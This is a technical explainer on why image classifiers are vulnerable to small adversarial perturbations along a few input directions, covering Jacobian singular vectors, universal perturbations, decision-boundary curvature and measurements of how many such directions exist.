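# Adversarial vulnerability along a few directions of a neural network's representations

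## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive along a few directions?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier assign an image to the wrong class with high confidence. The same classifier usually tolerates random noise that is many times larger, so size alone cannot explain the failure. An image made of thousands of numbers can vary in thousands of independent ways, and a network may barely respond to most of them but respond very strongly to a few.

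*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces research on misleading learned classifiers back to 2004. For deep networks, the usual starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. A standard numerical optimiser gave only approximate solutions, but on all the networks they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. By contrast, accuracy was still 51% under Gaussian noise with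 a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Talk of sensitive directions rests largely on this account, since a linear function's output changes at a fixed rate along each direction. Szegedy and his co-authors had offered a more complicated explanation a year earlier. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy pockets of very low probability, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

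### Budgets and access

There are two standard ways to measure whether a perturbation is small. The Euclidean budget, written ℓ2, limits the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The maximum-per-pixel budget, written ℓ∞, limits the largest change to any single value but not how many values change at once. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and a per-pixel budget of 8/255 to test networks that saw perturbed images throughout training, and a quarter of each for ordinary networks. An image in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. The usual score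 under either budget is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

Neither budget describes a real attacker very well, as Carlini and colleagues concede. Someone who wants to slip a malicious program past a detector needs the program to keep working, but has no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets on the grounds that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although a model that succeeds under them may still fail under those conditions.

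Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or must prepare the attack on a substitute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access, which falls between the two, and a "no-box" attacker with no direct access. It describes the white-box setting as the most common in evaluations because it permits the strongest attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as having very little value. This matters for any spectral defence, which constrains, trims or inspects singular values, singular vectors or principal components, because removing one set of directions shows little until an attacker who knows which ones were removed has tried the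 others.

### Inputs, activations and weights

A direction specifies which numbers to raise, which to lower, and by how much relative to one another. In the space of inputs, the numbers are pixel values, and a direction looks like a faint image that an attacker can add to a photograph.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations or representation, which can be treated as a point in a space. A direction in this space need not correspond to a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly excited individual units of a layer and those that most strongly excited random mixtures of units. The images in both kinds of set shared recognisable features, such as a particular pen stroke. They concluded that meaning in the upper layers belongs to the space as a whole. Checking neurons one at a time for weak points could therefore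 miss a weakness spread thinly over hundreds of them.

The weights form another space, usually the largest. A direction in it is a pattern of changes to those weights. Flipping bits in stored weights or planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger) changes the model itself. Carlini and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

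The singular vectors of a weight matrix are directions in the layer's input and output activations, not in weight space, even though they can be computed from the weights alone.

### The local linear picture

Suppose one raises a single input value slightly, records how far each output moves per unit of change, and repeats this for every input value. The resulting table is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. For a small perturbation δ of an input x, the network f behaves approximately as

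f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x.

Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks the formula is exact over a small region around the input, where no unit switches on or off. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) sets out that within this region the network is a product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Beyond it the formula is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how the network was trained. The paper reports the error on CIFAR-10 at increasing distances from test images. In networks with adversarial training, which uses perturbed examples, the approximation stayed good up to the largest perturbation allowed. In ordinary networks it was much worse, and the greatest gain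 of the Jacobian grew with distance from the image, so a Jacobian taken at the clean image may understate how fragile such a network is.

Singular value decomposition breaks the action of any matrix into three steps: the matrix rotates its input (perhaps with a reflection), stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and rotates the result. The input directions that end up on those axes are the right singular vectors vᵢ, and the stretching factors are the singular values σᵢ. An input of length 1 along vᵢ comes out with length σᵢ along some output direction uᵢ, so Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value. The matrix amplifies the top singular directions most and the bottom ones least, and bottom directions with singular values close to zero are called near-null.

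The literature often uses three summaries of the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest gain the matrix can give any input, σ₁. The Frobenius norm measures the matrix's total size and is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it roughly counts the directions with large gains. It equals the number of directions when all gains are equal and approaches 1 when one gain is much larger than the rest.

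### Two matrices of equal size

Suppose two layers each have four inputs and four outputs. The first has an even matrix, diag(1, 1, 1, 1), which passes each input through unchanged. The second has a lopsided matrix, diag(1.9, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36), which nearly doubles the first input and shrinks the rest to about a third of their size.

The two matrices have almost the same total size, as measured by the Frobenius norm. The even matrix has a norm of √4 = 2. For the lopsided one, the squares are 3.61 and three times 0.13, which add up to 4.00, so the norm is again 2 to three digits. The Frobenius norm also determines the average effect of random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) relies on the fact that if every entry of a random vector is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the mean squared length of the output equals the squared Frobenius norm. Such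 a vector has length 2 in four dimensions, so for a random perturbation of length 0.1, the mean squared output is 0.01 × 4/4 = 0.01 and the root-mean-square output is 0.1 for both matrices.

The two matrices differ in their worst case. With the even matrix, a perturbation of length 0.1 can't produce an output longer than 0.1, while the lopsided matrix turns a perturbation of the same length along its first axis into an output of length 0.19. The stable rank is 4 for the even matrix and 4.00/3.61, or about 1.1, for the lopsided one.

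In four dimensions, random testing would eventually find the sensitive direction, because some random perturbations lie close to it. In high dimensions, they almost never do. For example, a matrix with 10,000 inputs could have one singular value of 50 and the rest equal to about 0.87, which gives it the same Frobenius norm as the identity matrix of the same size. This matrix multiplies the length of 99% of random perturbations by at most about 1.6, but it multiplies the length of the worst possible perturbation by 50. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, noting that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

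Real classifiers behave much as this geometry predicts. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compared the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label with the shortest one that does so in a random direction. Near an image, the boundary between two classes looks almost flat, so the shortest path across is perpendicular to it. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along that perpendicular, so a perturbation in that direction must be about √d times longer to change the label. For the ImageNet classifier VGG-F, this factor is close to 400. The paper also tested the shortest label-changing perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which the theory predicts is √(d/m) times longer than the shortest overall. Across four pairings of network and dataset, with m between d/100 and d, the measured average was between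 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

These results complicate the idea of a few dangerous directions as much as they support it. Any flat boundary produces the √d gap, so a network's tolerance of noise is not evidence that it is unusually sensitive along a few directions. Although one direction crosses a flat boundary with the smallest change, many others also work. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long, which may still be invisible.

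Dimension plays a different role when the attack is limited per pixel. For a linear score with weights w, Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the best attack moves every pixel by the full allowance ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one-step attack gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network 89.4%. Training the deeper network on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. Its error on the attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Zero-mean noise has an expected overlap of zero with any given direction, so most of the noisy examples were not hard for the network. Training on the attack itself reduced the error to 17.9%.

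Recent measurements show that attacks on higher-resolution images need smaller changes per pixel. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack (one that succeeds with any wrong label) fell about fifteenfold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks.

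Testing with noise can also overstate a network's vulnerability to an attack. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues, from a theoretical model, that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity along the direction the attack finds and shifts it to others. A test with uniform noise would then detect sensitivity that the attack no longer exploits. An improvement in either average or worst-case sensitivity does not establish an improvement in the other.

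The worst directions also depend on how the attacker's budget is measured. If the attacker of the two small matrices can change each input by at most ε, with no separate cap on total length, the best choice is to move all four inputs by ε. The output then has length 2ε for both matrices, so the lopsided matrix is no more vulnerable than the even one by this measure. Measured by the largest single output, the lopsided matrix is again more vulnerable, with 1.9ε compared with ε for the even one. Singular vectors give the exact worst case when both inputs and outputs are measured by Euclidean length. For other pairs of norms, Roth and colleagues use the corresponding operator norm, which is the greatest gain when one norm measures the input and another the output. Computing it exactly for a per-pixel cap and a Euclidean output is NP-hard, which means it is believed to be infeasible in general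 for large matrices. Results about top singular vectors therefore apply only approximately to per-pixel attacks.

### From one layer to a whole network

The Lipschitz constant extends greatest gain to nonlinear functions. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, taken over all pairs of inputs for the global constant or over pairs within a region for a local one. For a matrix, with changes measured in Euclidean length, it equals the spectral norm. A rectified linear unit never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network built from linear layers and rectified linear units.

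Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation in 2013 for AlexNet, an image classifier from the previous year. They obtained a bound of 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 for the next four, and between 3 and 4 for the three fully connected layers at the end. The eight bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that a small bound guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the output much, but a large one does not show that adversarial examples exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, which later work on spectral defences took up.

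The product is so loose partly because it assumes that each layer's most amplified output falls exactly on the next layer's most sensitive input. Two copies of the lopsided matrix in a row meet this condition, so their combined gain is 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. If the second layer is instead diag(0.36, 1.9, 0.36, 0.36), which has the same singular values on different axes, the largest combined gain is 1.9 × 0.36, or about 0.68. The network then shrinks every perturbation, even though each layer strongly amplifies one direction. Barsbey and colleagues include terms for this alignment between layers in their bounds.

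A global constant can also be large because of how a network behaves where there are no data. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal classifier that is flat around every class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. It is robust wherever there are data, but its global constant is very large, so they prefer local measures. Barsbey and colleagues accept the looser global bounds and report that, in their experiments, these bounds correlate strongly with estimates of the local constants. The objection may therefore matter less for comparing similar networks than for certifying a single one.

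### Three claims to keep apart

When researchers say that a network is vulnerable along a few directions, they may mean that its sensitivity around one input is concentrated in a few directions, that different inputs share the same sensitive directions, or that a single layer's spectrum is dominated by a few large values. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Local concentration concerns the Jacobian at a particular input. Roth and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial perturbations align strongly with the right singular vectors that have the largest singular values, and less and less with the rest. Some concentration is automatic, however. A classifier with ten classes has ten output scores, so its input-to-score Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, regardless of the number of pixels. Only differences between scores decide the class, so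 at most nine independent directions can affect the decision to first order. Roth and colleagues used the Jacobian of the layer before the scores, where this limit does not apply in the same form. A claim of local concentration is informative only if the sensitivity occupies fewer directions than the number of outputs already dictates.

Even if a network is sensitive along only a few directions at each input, those directions may differ between inputs. A linear model has the same Jacobian everywhere, so every input has the same sensitive directions, but a deep network's Jacobian changes from input to input. For example, a thousand images could each have exactly one sensitive direction, all at right angles to one another. Every Jacobian would then have a stable rank of 1, but no two images would share a sensitive direction. One way to test for shared directions is to average the matrix J(x)ᵀJ(x)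 over many inputs and check whether a few directions still dominate the average. Shared directions don't guarantee a universal perturbation, which is a single change that makes a model fail on most inputs to which it is added, because one image may fail when pushed forwards along a shared direction and another only when pushed backwards.

Transfer between models is another separate property. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for one MNIST network, scaled them to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the altered digits on a second network trained on separate images. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by Gaussian noise of the same size. The two networks were therefore weak in similar directions around the same digit, but this doesn't show whether two digits are weak in similar directions within one network.

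A lopsided layer is the easiest of the three to establish, because checking for it requires only the weights. It is also the furthest from showing an actual failure, since other layers may shrink the direction that this one amplifies, as in the example with mismatched axes. The directions with the largest singular values may not be the only ones worth examining. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that research has tied vulnerability mainly to large singular values and has paid comparatively little attention to the bottom singular directions of intermediate layers.

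Experiments can still connect the claims. Barsbey and colleagues trained some fully connected networks to concentrate each layer's weight in a few neurons while holding the Frobenius norm fixed, and raised the Frobenius norm of others without encouraging concentration. Both changes made the networks easier to attack with perturbations made for individual images, but only concentration also made them vulnerable to universal perturbations.

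## How few are the directions in image classifiers?

The number depends on whether one counts directions for many images or for one. A direction can be counted because it changes the labels of many different images, or because a small change along it is enough to alter the label of a single image, in which case the directions counted must be perpendicular. Research on shared directions came first and suggested that a small subspace accounts for much of the vulnerability. Later measurements found dozens of directions around each image tested, and there were more to find when the search stopped.

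### One perturbation for most images

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked instead for a single vector v that changes the classifier's label when added to nearly any natural image. The norm of v must be at most ξ, and the label must change for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. The fooling rate is the fraction of images whose label changes. It includes images that were already misclassified, so it isn't simply one minus the robust accuracy.

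The search goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current v fails to change an image's label, the search computes the shortest further step that takes the altered image across a class boundary, adds this step to v and pulls v back within the norm limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and tested v on 50,000 others. With changes limited to 10 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, which are barely visible, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks of the time. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, the rate ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%.

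Random vectors of the same Euclidean length as the universal perturbation changed only 10% of the labels given by CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. By the √d rule of Fawzi and colleagues, random noise would have to be about 20,000 long to change most labels, ten times the length of the universal perturbation. If the class boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the noise. The difference in length is therefore evidence that the boundaries face in related directions.

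To find out what, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest label-changing perturbation r(x) for each of n images. This vector meets the boundary at a right angle, so it records which way the boundary faces near x. They scaled each one to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix,

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

The singular values of N measure how closely its columns line up. Because every column has length 1, the squared singular values add up to n, the number of columns, and each squared value divided by n is the average squared overlap between the columns and one direction in image space. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so all its columns lie along a single line and N has only one nonzero singular value. Columns drawn at random have no preferred direction, so their singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's fell much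 faster, which suggests that most of the boundary normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images.

A fast decay alone doesn't show that the subspace is dangerous, so they tested it on images they hadn't used to compute N. The first 100 singular vectors span less than 0.1% of the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph. A random vector of length 2,000 from that span changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector and 85% for the perturbation that the search had optimised.

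Although 38% is much lower than 85%, a simple argument limits how high it could be. If adding v moves an image across a flat boundary, adding −v moves it further from that boundary. So with one flat boundary near each image, vectors drawn at random from any subspace would change at most half of the labels on average. The limit isn't strict when there are many classes, because −v may cross a different boundary. Still, if random vectors had fooling rates far above one half, the directions the boundaries face would not be enough to explain them.

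The number 100 was chosen for the experiment and is not an estimate of how many shared directions exist. There is certainly more than one. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and ran the search again on GoogLeNet, they obtained five perturbations that all worked but were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Two random vectors in a 100-dimensional space typically have a normalised inner product of about that size, so the five perturbations could still come from one small subspace.

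A small subspace would also explain why the search needs so few images. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the search found a perturbation that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on unseen images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the five other networks, and the one for ResNet-152 changed between 45.5% and 50.5%.

Most of the altered images were classified into a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph linking each image class to the class it moved to under GoogLeNet's perturbation. The graph had separate clusters, each pointing mostly to one label. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space, but didn't test this.

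### Curvature along the shared directions

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how much of this a flat boundary could explain. They assumed for simplicity that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary and that the normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. Their theorem then guarantees a vector v of length

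ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

such that either v or −v changes the label for a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is the base of natural logarithms and ξ measures how far the normals stick out of the subspace. The length grows with √m, compared with √d for random noise.

For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1, and the bound is small. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that m is typically larger than the number of classes. Even with ξ = 0, setting m = 1,000 and δ = 0.15 gives a guaranteed length of about 350 times the distance to the boundary. Noise on ImageNet has to be about 390 times as long as that distance, so the theorem would guarantee almost no advantage over noise. The actual universal perturbation was only about 40 times as long as the typical distance. A flat boundary can explain why universal directions exist, but not why the perturbations along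 them are so short.

Their second theorem adds curvature. In their convention, a boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends round towards the image, so that someone moving sideways, parallel to the nearest stretch of boundary, will eventually run into it. If the boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions in an m-dimensional subspace shared by nearly all images, a universal perturbation exists with length

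ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m) · 1/κ + 1/√κ.

A sideways step of length t reduces the gap to the boundary by an amount proportional to κt². Because t is squared, steps in opposite directions work equally well, so the fooling rate of random vectors is no longer limited to one half. Curvature also reverses the effect of m. If the boundary is flat, a random vector has to overlap with the normal, and this overlap shrinks as the subspace grows. If the boundary is curved, the overlap is as likely to hinder as to help, so shrinking it makes the outcome more predictable. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, the bound falls from 10.4 times the distance for m = 10 to 5.4 times for m = 100, provided that the boundary is equally curved throughout the larger subspace.

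Real networks meet this last condition only up to a point. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the boundary point closest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the boundary bends at those points. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues spanned a subspace of shared, positively curved directions. On 1,000 unseen images, the boundary was also positively curved along these directions on average, but only when the subspace was small enough. Along random directions, it was almost flat.

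Random vectors from the curved subspace changed nearly 85% of labels on unseen images, at one fifth of the length random noise would have needed. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels on the same network. The original search algorithm had a fooling rate similar to that of the curved subspace but needed at least 2,000 images. This is good evidence that curvature matters to universal perturbations, but the quantitative test used one small network on small images. For ImageNet, the paper shows only cross-sections of the boundary.

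The size of the subspace also explains why an early attempt at retraining failed. In 2016 the group fine-tuned VGG-F on images altered by ten universal perturbations. This lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and after another round the rate was 80.0%. According to the 2017 account, ten vectors cover only part of a subspace in which most vectors are harmful.

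### Shared directions from a hidden layer

Both of these methods start from the decision boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, instead chose a hidden layer and, without computing the boundary, looked for the input change that would most disturb that layer's activations across a batch of images. They assumed that a large disturbance there would also change the label.

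For each image x, they computed the Jacobian J(x) of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels, then stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix J. They looked for the vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1, which they call a (p, q)-singular vector. With p = q = 2, this is the ordinary leading right singular vector of J, so the method is a version of the test for shared directions that averages J(x)ᵀJ(x) over inputs. They set p to infinity, which limits the change to each pixel, and used q = 10. For one layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would have filled about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that multiplies the matrix by vectors without storing it.

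At a per-pixel limit of 10 out of 255, a vector computed from the best layer of VGG-19 changed the network's labels for 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images. The best results were 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. A vector computed from 16 images changed 56% of the labels on VGG-19. In the same comparison, the 2016 search algorithm reached roughly 20% with 128 images, and Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate from its published results that it would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

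A method based on hidden layers and one based on boundaries both found shared directions, which makes it less likely that these are an artefact of either method. The vector from VGG-19 also transferred well, changing 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet50's, in both cases more than the best vector computed for the network itself. The patterns looked like dense fields of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they disrupt the edge detection that image networks of any design learn in their early layers.

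In their figures, the gain of a single layer also predicts failure poorly. In VGG-16, one early layer had a singular value of about 1,166, and its vector changed 52% of labels. A deeper layer had a singular value more than five times as large, about 6,283, but its vector changed only 50%. Layers differ in the scale of their activations, so raw gains are of little use for comparing layers. Singular values matched vulnerability better across networks. The VGG networks had much larger singular values than ResNet50 and were easier to fool.

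### The directions that carry the classification

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that removing the few shared directions that make networks vulnerable would also lower their accuracy on ordinary images, because networks use the same directions to classify those images.

They applied the 2017 curvature method separately to each class, using the boundary between that class and all the others. They then moved images along the resulting directions and measured how the class scores changed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting a faint diamond pattern changed the label of a deer picture to "frog", and did the same to most other pictures. Moving a frog picture either way along another direction changed its label. The curves of class score against distance moved had much the same shape for nearly every image and differed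 mainly in their starting height, as though the network added up a separate contribution from each direction.

This gives the shared subspace a concrete meaning. The strength of a particular pattern makes the network more or less likely to choose a class, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. This also fits the finding that universal perturbations cause the network to give most images one of a few labels.

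Jetley and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these directions by projecting images onto subspaces and measuring accuracy. A few strongly curved directions for each class often recovered most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed very little until many were included. The researchers then measured how much of various adversarial perturbations lay in the same subspaces. The subspaces that contained most of the perturbation were also the ones that preserved most of the accuracy.

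In a further experiment, Jetley and colleagues restricted the DeepFool attack to chosen subspaces. DeepFool approximates the shortest label-changing perturbation by repeatedly treating the nearby decision boundary as flat. The attack found short perturbations only in subspaces that carried useful information for classification, and needed much longer ones in other subspaces.

They also found that the directions can be identified without using curvature. Stacking DeepFool perturbations into a matrix and taking its singular vectors, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had done in 2016, gave the same pattern of accuracy. First derivatives and curvature seem to identify largely the same directions in these networks, so the linear and curvature-based explanations of adversarial examples are closer than the 2017 paper's contrast between them implies.

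Jetley and colleagues showed the downside of removing directions in a test on AlexNet. They shrank each ImageNet photograph and enlarged it again, which discards fine detail and many input directions. They then applied DeepFool perturbations computed for the unmodified network, at their original length and at ten times that length.

| Size after shrinking (pixels per side) | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | Fooling rate, ten times the length |
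|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

DeepFool perturbations stop just past the boundary, so losing even a small part of one can undo it, and this makes the defence look effective at the original length. Perturbations ten times as long restored most of the damage, though they were still only about 1.5% to 2% of the length of an average image. An attack designed for the network with the resizing step included was as effective as before. Accuracy also fell by almost ten percentage points at the smallest size.

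The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, because it tested ordinary networks with some of their input directions removed after training. A network trained from the start to rely on other patterns might avoid at least part of the trade-off. Jetley and colleagues say that an effective defence would have to change how networks use features.

### How success depends on dimension

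The work on shared directions uses carefully chosen subspaces, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could do in a random one. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* by restricting the attack on each image to a new random subspace V of the input space X. Some subspaces allowed changes only to randomly chosen pixel values, while others were spanned by random perpendicular directions.

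They found that success doesn't depend separately on the budget ε and the dimension of V. For perturbations limited in the ℓp norm, with p greater than 1, it depends almost entirely on the single quantity

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a per-pixel limit, p is infinite and q = 1, so the budget is multiplied by the ratio of dimensions. For a Euclidean limit, p = q = 2, and the factor is the square root of the ratio, in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted attack success against this scaled budget, the curves for very different subspace sizes nearly coincided. This held for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

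A linear classifier with weights w and offset b is enough to derive the formula. Let the columns of U be a basis of V that preserves ℓp length. The distance from x to the boundary, measured within V, is then

|wᵀx + b| / ‖wᵀU‖_q.

If V consists of randomly chosen pixel values, the sum of |wᵢ|^q over those pixels is on average dim V / dim X times the sum over all pixels. The q-th root of this ratio is the factor in the formula. The result is approximate even for a linear model, because the last step replaces a random quantity with its typical value. For p = 1 the argument fails, and the measured curves line up less well.

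An attacker who can alter only 1% of an image's values, chosen at random, needs ten times the Euclidean budget or a hundred times the per-pixel budget to have the same chance of success as one who can alter them all. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 would then have to exceed the entire range of pixel values. With 10% of the values, the budget has to grow much less, and Godfrey and colleagues saw success drop markedly only below about 10%.

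The formula also shows what was special about the 100 shared directions in CaffeNet. In a random subspace of 100 dimensions out of 150,000, an attacker would need a Euclidean budget about 39 times the usual one. On ImageNet that is roughly 2,000, the length Moosavi-Dezfooli's group used. For a typical image, even a random 100-dimensional subspace therefore contains a successful perturbation of this length, but the attacker has to find the right vector for that image. In the shared subspace, a single vector drawn without looking at the images worked on nearly 38% of them.

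An attacker who can only query the model can use such subspaces to reduce the number of queries, but according to the formula, a poorly chosen subspace requires a larger perturbation budget. Godfrey and colleagues stress that their results describe random subspaces and that specific ones can do better.

### Counting directions around one image

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count the perpendicular directions that lead across a boundary within a given perturbation budget. They focused especially on perturbations that also fool a second network, and estimated that these span a space of about 25 dimensions.

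Their method looks for many perpendicular vectors that all overlap with the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. The squared overlaps between a vector of length 1 and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so if k directions overlap with it equally, each overlap is at most 1/√k. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r, an attacker with Euclidean budget ε needs an overlap of at least r/ε to reach it, which allows up to (ε/r)² perpendicular directions. A budget five times the distance to the boundary allows 25. A count of these directions therefore means little without the budget, and even a completely linear model can have 25.

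In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how the 2017 method handled pixel limits. After constructing perpendicular vectors, the method clipped the altered images to keep every pixel in its legal range, which changed the directions of the perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped vectors was exactly perpendicular. The number of vectors therefore can't be read directly as a dimension. This doesn't show that the true number is smaller, because vectors can span 25 dimensions without being perpendicular.

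Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into their own search method. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks under study classified correctly.

The search found 50 such directions for every image. It stopped there because continuing would have taken too much computation, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so 50 is only a lower bound. Even 50 is more than linear boundaries would allow. If the boundary near an image were a single flat surface, the first vector would be normal to it, and every direction perpendicular to that vector would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. With a linear classifier for ten classes, the search would end after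 at most nine vectors, leaving the pixel limits aside. The network's boundary must therefore cross many more perpendicular directions around the image than a linear classifier's would.

The networks were also vulnerable along the later directions. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, on images moved a given Euclidean distance along the first or tenth direction. Their accuracies on clean images were 95.3% and 90.8%, respectively.

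| Length of perturbation | Ordinary, direction 1 | Ordinary, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions fooled the ordinary network on every image. The median length needed was a little over 0.1 for the first direction and below 0.25 for the tenth. By the √d rule, a random direction would need about 55 times the shortest length, or more than 5. People could begin to notice the ordinary network's perturbations only beyond the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

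Adversarial training increased all the distances and made the first direction stand out more at the budget used in training. A move of length 0.5 along the first direction reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, while a move of the same length along the tenth reduced it by fewer than four. Testing only later directions would therefore have made this network look much more robust than it is.

The decision boundary could still be close only along the perpendicular axes and far away between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distance grew smoothly as they added dimensions, but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the axes. The same pattern appeared in a second, larger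 architecture. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, because a scattered set would not fill a connected region like this.

These averages may somewhat understate the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if it reached the boundary while all pixels were still in their legal range. For the ordinary network, this left as few as 40% of the random directions in some subspaces. The farther away the boundary is along a direction, the more likely a pixel is to leave its legal range first, so the excluded directions probably had longer distances than average. On the other hand, the search finds each axis only approximately, and a better optimiser could find shorter perturbations.

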